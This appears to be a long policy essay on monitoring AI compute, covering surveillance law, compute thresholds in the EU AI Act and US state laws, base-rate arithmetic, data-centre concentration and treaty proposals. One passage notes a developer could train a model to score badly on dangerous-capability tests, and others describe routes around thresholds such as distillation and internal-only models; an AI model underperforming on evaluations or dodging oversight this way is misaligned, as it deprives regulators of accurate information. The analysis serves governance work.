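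In *Big Brother Watch v the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to bulk interception, dividing the process into stages. The agency first intercepts communications and stores them briefly, then applies search terms to them. Analysts examine the results, and the agency keeps or shares what they find. The court held that the interference with privacy increases from one stage to the next, and so does the need for safeguards.

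The court allowed bulk interception on the condition that it had what the court called end-to-end safeguards. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and independent bodies must approve the operation at the outset, supervise it, and be able to review it afterwards. Britain's system fell short in three ways. A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not have to state the categories of search terms. Staff did not need prior internal approval to use search terms linked to a particular person.

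The court's finding is consistent with the favourable British review. Anderson assessed how useful the powers were, while the court assessed whether the law controlled one of them well enough. The court was also judging an older law, which Parliament had by then replaced with one that required a judge to approve warrants before they took effect.

Anderson notes that under European law, a state interferes with privacy when it collects, stores or filters people's data, even if no human sees it. A European government would therefore have to justify a filter that scans everyone's messages, however few it stores.

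### Discrimination

In war, the principle of discrimination forbids soldiers to attack civilians deliberately. Intelligence officers have more freedom. Miller thinks an officer might be justified in deceiving a terrorist's innocent relative to get information, although killing the relative would certainly be wrong. The difference is that life matters much more than privacy. Bellaby thinks something about the target must make it legitimate, such as posing a threat or working for a state's security services. He would allow mild collection on people loosely connected to a threat, and harsher methods only if evidence of deeper involvement emerged.

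Bulk collection is hard to reconcile with this principle, because the agency knows in advance that most of the data will concern innocent people. Bellaby concludes that the NSA's mass programmes had no just cause, since no clear and direct threat justified violating so many people's privacy. Miller thinks that keeping data anonymous until a search identifies a suspect reduces the problem considerably but may not remove it.

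Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act authorises a programme that selects individual targets. The government compels communications companies to help it collect the contents of calls and emails when it reasonably believes that the target is a foreigner abroad. PCLOB's 2014 report on this programme was much more positive than its report on phone records. According to Anderson, the board found that Section 702 had helped to uncover previously unknown terrorist plots and that over a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it. PCLOB thought this unsurprising, since the agency needed a reason to target each person.

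Distinguishing between people can thus make collection more useful and fairer. But Section 702 targets are not necessarily suspects. PCLOB noted that the government could target foreigners who had no part in terrorism or any other illegitimate activity. PCLOB described the programme as targeted, but Anderson found that it closely resembled one type of British bulk interception.

Americans who communicate with a foreign target can also end up in the database. When PCLOB reviewed Section 702 again in 2023, it still found the programme valuable, but its members split three to two over how to protect these Americans. The majority wanted the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve searches for their communications. The distinction between building and searching a database matters here because an agency can select its foreign targets carefully and then search the results for people it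 could not have targeted. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to require warrants for such searches on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years, to April 2026.

### Applying the principles to compute

The four-premise argument for narrow monitoring is largely about necessity. If its premises are true, a government does not need to monitor anyone beyond a few facilities. If one of them is false, broader monitoring might be necessary, but it could still be disproportionate.

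Much of the British case for bulk interception concerned targets abroad, where companies might not cooperate. A government can order a domestic cloud company to produce a suspect's records, so it is harder to argue that the government needs its own copy of the usage logs of all 50,000 cloud customers. The argument for broad collection is stronger for clusters in a hostile country, where the government cannot order anyone to produce records.

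The register of 400 large clusters is easier to justify. It records little about each cluster, and a government may have no other way to find the 40 that deserve a closer look. That makes it a reasonable first resort in Miller's sense. The government would still need separate reasons for each later use of the register, especially one unrelated to dangerous AI, such as deciding which companies to tax.

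### Whether firms have a weaker claim to privacy

Most owners of large clusters are companies, and a company probably has a weaker claim to privacy than a person. Bellaby bases the value of privacy on individuals' vital interests, such as autonomy and self-worth, and holds that people have a stronger claim to privacy over more intimate information. A company has no intimate life, and though it has trade secrets, losing them mostly costs it money, which a government could at least try to repay. A law that made firms report how many chips they own would therefore be much easier to defend than one that made people report how many books they own.

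The difference shrinks as monitoring gets deeper, because people keep their claim to privacy when a developer stores their words in training data and chat logs. Some cloud customers are also individuals, so a provider's record of a graduate student renting eight chips is a record about a person.

Monitoring companies can affect the public too. A government that knows how much compute every AI developer uses, and can threaten to restrict it, could pressure a developer whose chatbot criticises the president. The developer's users might never find out. Fussey and Murray argue that any assessment of surveillance should include its effects on society as well as on the people under surveillance. That applies here even if the company has hardly any right to privacy.

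### Whether a possible catastrophe justifies any breadth

Advocates of compute monitoring want to prevent disasters that could kill millions of people, and a large enough disaster seems to justify almost any amount of surveillance. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill ten million people, and that logging every cloud customer's usage would reduce this year's risk of one by 1 in 100,000. The expected benefit would be:

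10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 lives

Saving a hundred lives is a strong reason to give up the privacy of some billing records. But the same calculation would justify reading every biologist's email if that reduced the risk by the same amount. If the possible disaster were human extinction, it would justify nearly any monitoring that reduced the risk.

Thomsen's comparison of all the options deals with part of the problem. If watching only the largest clusters would save 95 of the 100 lives, then the case for logging everyone depends on the other five lives. This limits the case for logging everyone, though the remaining benefit also grows with the size of the disaster.

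The claimed reduction in risk also needs evidence. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and a real advocate might have little more evidence for their own. Terrorism was a serious threat when PCLOB examined the phone records programme, but the programme had done almost nothing to reduce it. Anderson put the burden on the agencies to prove that their powers were useful. A monitor of compute should have to explain which dangerous projects it would catch, how it would recognise them and what it could do in time.

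Anyone who counts unlikely benefits of monitoring, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a pandemic, should also count unlikely disasters it could cause, such as a similar chance of helping a dictator. A government might use records of all computing to suppress its opponents, or a foreign power might steal the records to find the best data centres to attack. Bellaby stresses that a state's security measures can themselves threaten the people they are meant to protect.

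Bellaby also proposes a firmer limit, arguing that people need all their vital interests met, so extra physical safety cannot make up for having no privacy. This is a good argument against trading a lot of privacy for a little more safety in a country that is already safe. It is less convincing when the threat is to everyone's survival, because people have to be alive to benefit from privacy.

These limits could still allow broad monitoring. A shallow register of every cluster would probably be justified if there were good evidence that it would substantially reduce the risk of mass death and that nothing narrower would. Reading what people did on those clusters would need separate evidence that it would reduce the risk further.

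### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance, which covers restrictions on chips as well as monitoring. The guardrails match the three principles fairly well, although Sastry and colleagues do not derive them from just war theory.

| Guardrail | Principle it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI | Discrimination | How small is small enough |
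| Use privacy-preserving practices and technologies | Necessity | What to do if they do not work well enough |
| Use compute-based controls only where acting before any harm occurs is justified | Necessity and proportionality | How much evidence of danger a government needs |
| Periodically review which computing technologies to control | Necessity | Who can end a control that no longer helps |
| Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to all controls | Proportionality | Who approves and supervises each stage |

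The requirement to justify acting in advance is probably the most important guardrail, because there are other ways to deal with dangerous AI besides monitoring. For many harms, such as fraud, a government can wait until someone breaks the law and then punish them, but it cannot sensibly do that with a pandemic. The requirement would therefore allow monitoring to prevent mass death but not to catch every misuse of a chatbot.

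The guardrail on safeguards is vaguer than the standard the European court set in *Big Brother Watch*. A government could satisfy the guardrail with an annual report and an appeals office. To meet the court's standard, it would need independent approval before monitoring began and separate checks when officials searched the records, examined the results and shared them.

None of the five clearly requires a government to show, after a few years, that monitoring has worked. The phone-records programme ran for years before PCLOB looked for results and found almost none. The periodic reviews would be a good time to check how many reports led to an investigation, how many investigations found a real danger, and whether officials could have found it without the reports.

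The exemption for small-scale computing limits the scope of monitoring more than any other safeguard, but its value depends on where the threshold between small and large is set. If the threshold is too high, or if small clusters can produce dangerous models, the exemption also protects the projects that the government most needs to find.

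## Choosing what to look at: compute thresholds and other triggers

Most lawmakers who want to separate large AI computing from small have used a compute threshold, which applies duties or scrutiny to any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. A threshold makes sense only if dangerous capabilities require far more compute than ordinary users have, which is the first premise of the argument for narrow monitoring.

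### What a threshold stands in for

A compute threshold relies on a chain of inferences from training compute to danger, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists. More training compute, with data and parameters to match, lowers a model's loss, or the error in its predictions. Models with lower loss are usually better at real tasks, and more capable models have more potential for harm.

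According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, the first of these links is fairly smooth but the second is not. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers will show a jump even when the model improved steadily. That may be right, but regulators could still face a sudden increase in risk, because an exploit does no damage until it is correct.

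Compute still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. It also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. A large run costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer review, and judging their danger during that review.

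### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act was the first of the laws now in force, and regulators apply two compute thresholds under it. California and New York use a higher threshold.

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
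| EU, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, testing, risk reduction, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model, reports of critical safety incidents |
| California, SB 53, large developers | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Also a published plan for managing catastrophic risks |
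| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar pair of tests | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |

The lower European threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which call compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because the models in its examples that fell below 10²³ FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits. Parameter count alone does not determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, while one with 600 million falls above it because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

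The 10²⁵ threshold matters more for dangerous capabilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that compute. A model with 50 billion active parameters, roughly the number in Mistral Large 4, would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. The duties that follow include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave (*Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

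A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. It cannot get an exemption by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results, number of users or access to tools.

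A report of total FLOP reveals only how much computing was done, the third of the five levels of access, but it can lead to much deeper scrutiny. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including some about security and independent testing. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

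Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act, so an accident in a test environment may not be covered. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports Huijts's reading, because it excludes models used for research before they go on the market. A developer that kept its most capable model in-house might therefore never have to report it in Europe, however much compute it used.

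### False alarms and missed dangers

A threshold also determines how often a monitor's later checks are right. In an invented example, a country's data centres run 50,000 AI computing jobs a year, of which 20 are dangerous. The monitor's test catches 95% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

true alarms = 0.95 × 20 = 19

false alarms = 0.01 × 49,980 ≈ 500

About 96% of the alarms are false, although the test is right 99% of the time. Harmless jobs outnumber dangerous ones by 2,500 to one, so even a low error rate produces many more false alarms than correct ones.

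If the monitor instead tests only the 300 largest jobs, and these include 18 of the 20 dangerous ones, it raises about 17 true alarms and 3 false ones. It misses three dangerous jobs, two because they are too small to be tested and one because the test fails to flag it. The table adds an intermediate threshold, at which 19 of the dangerous jobs are large enough to test.

| Jobs tested | True alarms | False alarms | Dangerous jobs missed | Share of alarms that are false |
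|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 300 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 15% |
| Largest 5,000 | 18 | 50 | 2 | 74% |
| All 50,000 | 19 | 500 | 1 | 96% |

Testing all 50,000 jobs finds two more dangerous jobs than testing only the largest 300, but it adds about 250 false alarms for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what officials do after an alarm. If they email the customer to ask what the job was, sending 250 emails is a tiny burden compared with the benefit of stopping an engineered pandemic. If they seize the customer's machines for a month, the programme would ruin hundreds of innocent businesses every year. A better test would help, but it would have to wrongly flag only one in 15,000 harmless jobs for alarms across all 50,000 jobs to be as reliable as those from the largest 300.

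A file of alarms from only the 300 largest jobs would be fairly targeted by the National Research Council's measure, while a file of alarms from all 50,000 jobs would be bulk. Someone still has to know the size of every job to pick out the largest.

The most important number in the example is the 18 dangerous jobs, out of 20, that are among the largest 300. If small jobs became more capable and that number fell to 9, the monitor would catch about 9 dangerous jobs and miss about 11. Three-quarters of its alarms would still be correct, so officials who judged the programme by the accuracy of its alarms could easily fail to notice that it was missing most of the dangerous jobs.

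### Algorithmic progress

The compute needed for a given capability falls every year as developers find better ways to train models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to 60. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

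The difference between 3 and 60 is enormous after a few years. Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today:

- At a factor of 3 a year, it needs about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took. That is still a job for thousands of chips.
- At a factor of 60, it falls below Europe's lower line within two years. After three years it needs about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one of DeepSeek's chips could do in 16 days at the speed it averaged in that run.

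Extrapolating the faster rate for three years would be rash. But Barnett takes the end point seriously and notes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things. Loss and the ability to do tasks improve at different rates, so estimates based on them can differ. Estimates also depend on what counts as training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model looks very efficient if the estimate leaves out the larger model's compute. Followers can also copy methods that the leaders had to discover, so estimates of how quickly followers catch up should be higher than estimates of how quickly leaders improve. The higher estimates are often more relevant to monitoring, because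 a monitor needs to know whether someone with few chips can reach a capability by any route, including distillation.

There is also some confusion about which way a threshold should move. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP by 2017, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* later counted over 200. The European Commission says it may update its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold so that it still singles out the most advanced models, which would probably mean raising it.

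Raising the threshold as the frontier advances is sensible if danger comes from being at the frontier, where nobody yet knows what a model can do. However, help with building a biological weapon does not become less dangerous when a better model comes out. A threshold meant to catch a fixed capability has to fall as algorithms improve, unless defences improve too. A monitor concerned with both kinds of danger would need to raise one threshold and lower another.

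### Capability that training compute misses

Changes after the main training run can also add a lot of capability for little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that current methods, such as better prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. In Europe, someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute of the original training. For models above the upper line, that means at least a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch took about that much compute, so hardly anyone who fine-tunes such a model will use enough to become its provider.

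Specialised models may need even less compute. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, so that it looked for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Somebody would still have to make and deliver a weapon, but no threshold near 10²⁵ FLOP would have flagged the work. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ for those trained primarily on biological sequences. To enforce the lower threshold, a monitor would have to find out what was in the training data as well as how much compute was used.

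The objection to compute thresholds that has gained the most force since governments first wrote them concerns inference. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, which worked through a question step by step before answering and did better on many tasks the longer it ran. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a vetoed California bill.

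Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) collect newer cases in *Position*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff. Extra inference let a model with only four billion parameters match o3-mini, a later OpenAI model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They add that users can gain capability from scaffolds, software that gives a model tools and organises its work into steps. A Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate one around Anthropic's coding tool in autumn 2025. Special data can also help, and in some research it improved capability as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

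Dangerous amounts of inference can take little compute compared with training. By the rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token, DeepSeek-V3 could produce ten billion tokens of reasoning, enough for an attacker to do a great deal, for about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than a four-thousandth of the compute used to train it. Barnett suggests that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of compute, they may be feasible only on big clusters that a government already monitors. That may hold for the most extreme uses.

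### What counts towards the total

People who agree on a threshold can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs that it restarts, or the compute that generates artificial training data. They note that training after the main run once took about 1% of total training compute and now takes perhaps 10 to 20%.

The European Commission answers many of these questions. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count experiments whose only use was to inform its staff. Estimates have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took slightly more than 10²⁵.

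The Commission's answer on distillation is its weakest, because a developer may leave the larger model's training compute out of its count. It could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller distilled model that has much of the same ability but falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but would first have to learn how capable that model was.

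### The case for thresholds despite this

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these points. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes several ways to address them. Regulators can update the threshold regularly, add other criteria, or set the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin for later improvements. However, a lower threshold covers more developers. If later improvements can be equivalent to a twentyfold increase in compute, a government worried about models at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to set its threshold at 5 × 10²⁴, half the current European one.

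A better defence of a threshold is that it can give governments time to prepare. The largest models will usually reach a new capability first, so monitoring them can reveal it before it spreads to people with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and people outside the monitored facilities can manage 10²⁴. Algorithms would have to become 100 times more efficient before those people could produce it. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, that takes a little over four years, long enough to develop vaccines or repair a lot of software. At a factor of 60 a year, it takes about 13 months. Publication or theft of the weights could end the delay at once.

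So the first premise is probably true of the first general-purpose model to reach a dangerous capability, but it becomes less true each year after that. It is unreliable for specialised models from the start.

Barnett wants to keep the premise true by slowing the research that undermines it. Under the plan he analyses, states would prohibit training above a threshold and restrict research into more capable or more efficient AI. They could enforce this by keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. The number of people who can advance the frontier is fairly small, which makes the plan more feasible. But it would shift monitoring from machines to people, including what they think about and tell each other. This is a serious drawback, because the main attraction of monitoring compute was that it left people alone.

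### Three other triggers

A monitor could select on something other than training compute.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capabilities | Dangerous models of any size, if someone tests them | Untested models, and abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Deep, because testers need the model itself; broad if everyone must test |
| The developer | Everything a large firm does, including small models and internal use | Small firms, thieves, and users who adapt published models | Deep, but on a handful of firms |
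| Suspicion of a customer | Small jobs by someone with a known link to a threat | Anyone who has given no sign of bad intent | Deep, on very few people |

Tested capabilities come closest to what a monitor cares about, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists reasons not to rely on them alone. Tests are expensive and have no agreed standard, and a developer could train a model to score badly on the dangerous parts. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Testing also comes late, since the model already exists by then and someone could have stolen or misused it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask the narrower question of what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

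Another problem, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation. A government can avoid this by making tests compulsory, but it then has to decide which models must be tested, and testing every small model would be very broad. Europe's compute threshold is partly a way of making that decision.

### Watching the developer

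Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on research into advanced, general-purpose AI. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build such systems. They compare the approach with the regulation of banks, whose products also change too quickly for rules about each one.

A trigger that applies to developers can cover risks that no rule about individual models can. For example, a foreign state might steal a valuable training method that a firm had protected poorly. Or a firm might have a capable autonomous agent without dangerous biology knowledge and a weaker model with it, and the danger could come from using the two together. The trigger would also have covered o1-mini, because OpenAI made it.

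The proposed $1 billion spending threshold is less good at finding newcomers. DeepSeek-V3's training run would have cost about $5.6 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, which is under 1% of the threshold. Staff and failed experiments would make a developer's total spending much higher, but a capable firm could plausibly stay well below $1 billion. California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds has a similar but smaller gap, because a firm with little revenue still has some duties if its model crosses the compute threshold.

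Outside evaluators who work inside a company are the most intrusive version of this approach. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that much of what Amodei wanted had been European law since August 2025. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

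An embedded evaluator could see a model while the company was still training it and learn how staff used it before release. Huijts thinks European law mostly leaves out these stages. The evaluator might also see trade secrets and users' conversations, which makes this the deepest form of monitoring. Consent makes it easier to justify than a forced inspection, but a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and a reckless developer is unlikely to make one. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may also hesitate to criticise it. A legal duty to admit evaluators chosen by a regulator would solve most of these problems.

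### Suspecting a customer

Specific suspicion, like a threshold, raises the proportion of dangerous jobs among those tested. In the base-rate example, one in 2,500 of all 50,000 jobs is dangerous, compared with about one in 17 of the largest 300. If tips from banks, informants and foreign governments produced a list of 100 jobs, ten of them dangerous, the same test would give nine or ten true alarms and about one false one. Some of the jobs it caught could be far too small to reach any threshold.

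It would also miss at least ten of the 20, because nobody had tipped off the monitor about them. Suspicion is a suitable trigger for finding people who mean harm and leave traces of it, such as a customer who has tried to buy pathogens. It is nearly useless for finding a respectable company that trains a dangerous model by accident. A compute threshold is better at finding the company but usually worse at finding the customer. These two triggers therefore overlap less than other pairs, so a government gains more by using both.

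The grounds for suspicion matter as much as having a suspicion at all. If officials could act on a customer's nationality or field of study, the list might grow to 5,000 jobs, 12 of them dangerous, and about four-fifths of the alarms would again be false. Most of those alarms would flag foreign students and biologists.

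## How the physical concentration of compute affects monitoring

The second premise of the argument for narrow monitoring is that the compute needed for dangerous models sits in a few places that a monitor can find. The concentration could be among the factories that make AI chips, the data centres that house them, or the firms and countries that own them, and which it is affects what a monitor can learn. If a few factories make all the chips, a government can count new chips as they leave, but that count doesn't show where the chips sold three years ago are now.

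### Factories, data centres and owners

According to Barnett, a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide essential inputs, such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to each chip. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) put the number of advanced factories in the dozens.

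China is building its own supply chain but is far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the American chipmaker Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its Chinese rival Huawei in 2026, and expects that gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028. It also expects Nvidia to get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei by then. Together, these gaps mean Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

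Data centres are less concentrated, though the largest are enormous. By November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has the most power at 1,037 megawatts, more than 20 times as much as the site Mistral planned near Paris. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, has the most compute, equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. (Analysts convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can compare sites.)

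These sites hold a large share of the world's AI compute, but probably not most of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44% of the total in September, when it had 86 sites. If the rest were in sites of the same average size, there would be about 195 sites in all. The database concentrates on large sites, so the actual number is probably much higher.

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, but the world's total almost certainly grew by far more than the 28% needed for them to end up with more compute than before. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the total in January, which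 implies that owners outside the five held more than four million H100 equivalents.

The best figures by country are older. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems, counting only those with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The United States hosted about 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019, when government laboratories still had many of the largest machines.

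The sample covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one missing site could noticeably change the shares. Pilz and colleagues checked their national figures against other data and think the figures are broadly representative. The Chinese figure is still the most doubtful. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

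### What concentration gives a monitor

A building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds such sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, then studies them in satellite images and sometimes with drones or thermal cameras (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). If it does not know which chips a site has, it estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80% of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the New Carlisle site, that means a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts.

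That is imprecise, but Epoch AI has no power to inspect anything or demand records. A government that can order electricity companies to hand over data should do considerably better at home. The method also works to some extent abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2.

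Because ownership is concentrated, a regulator could ask about 71% of the world's AI compute by writing to five companies, though some of that compute is in countries where the companies might not be free to answer. Concentration by country makes treaties easier because fewer governments have to take part for a treaty to work (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). If the shares in the supercomputer data are right, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90% of total compute.

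Because so few factories make AI chips, states could monitor the factories instead of data centres. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which rival states could verify in this way. It would be one of the least intrusive ways of limiting AI, because nobody would need to know what anyone computed, though it would probably also be one of the most expensive.

### What it leaves out

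The size of a data centre does not show what it is used for. Epoch AI notes that a site can run many workloads at once or divide its chips among several users. Its user may also be a different company from its owner. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, but lists Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. The building would look much the same from above whichever company was training a model in it.

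Concentration therefore mostly helps with the first level of access, the location of the chips. A monitor can identify the customer, the second level, by questioning the owner, but rarely from satellite images alone.

Epoch AI says that data centres under about 100 megawatts are also harder to find and can add up to a lot of power. Whether missing them matters depends on what such a site could train.

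### How long a large training run takes

The time a run takes depends on the compute it needs, the number of chips, and the useful speed of each chip. Pilz and colleagues give Colossus 1 a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second for its 200,000 chips, or 10¹⁵ each. Real training runs never reach the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At the 40% utilisation that the same researchers assume, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, slightly more than DeepSeek's chips averaged. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's upper threshold:

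10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 289,000 chip-days

That is 289 days on 1,000 chips, or about 50 years on 16. When training becomes more efficient, the time falls in proportion.

| H100-equivalents | Today (10²⁵ FLOP) | After a tenfold gain in efficiency (10²⁴) | After a hundredfold gain (10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
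| 1,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |

The table assumes that the chips work together without extra losses, which is harder with 100,000 chips than with 16. Sites that satellites miss could still cross the European threshold within weeks. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents and could cross it in under three days. The site Mistral planned near Paris, with 13,800 chips and 44 megawatts, would take about 21 days if each chip ran at the speed of an H100.

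Satellite monitoring can find the data centers used to train the very largest models, but it may miss many that could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A government would need electricity records, sales records or reports from owners to find those.

The same calculation gives the smallest cluster worth watching. Suppose a monitor wants to know about every cluster that could finish the run within a year:

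smallest cluster = FLOP needed ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds in a year)

A capability that requires about 800 chips today would require 80 after a tenfold gain in efficiency and 8, which fit in a single server, after a hundredfold gain. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a hundredfold gain could take from 13 months to a little over four years. Many more people own 8 chips than own 800, so monitoring for a fixed capability has to become broader every year, even if its aims stay the same.

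Faster chips have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues found that the chips in leading systems became about 1.6 times as fast each year. A law that exempted clusters of fewer than 800 chips would therefore exempt increasingly powerful clusters, unless it set the threshold in H100-equivalents or another unit of performance.

### The case for watching small clusters too

Some researchers conclude that governments should soon set a very low limit on the size of training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could kill everyone. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP,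 less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

The coalition would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect university departments and small start-ups as well as large companies. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing clusters using sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The owners would have to give up their chips or move them to a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

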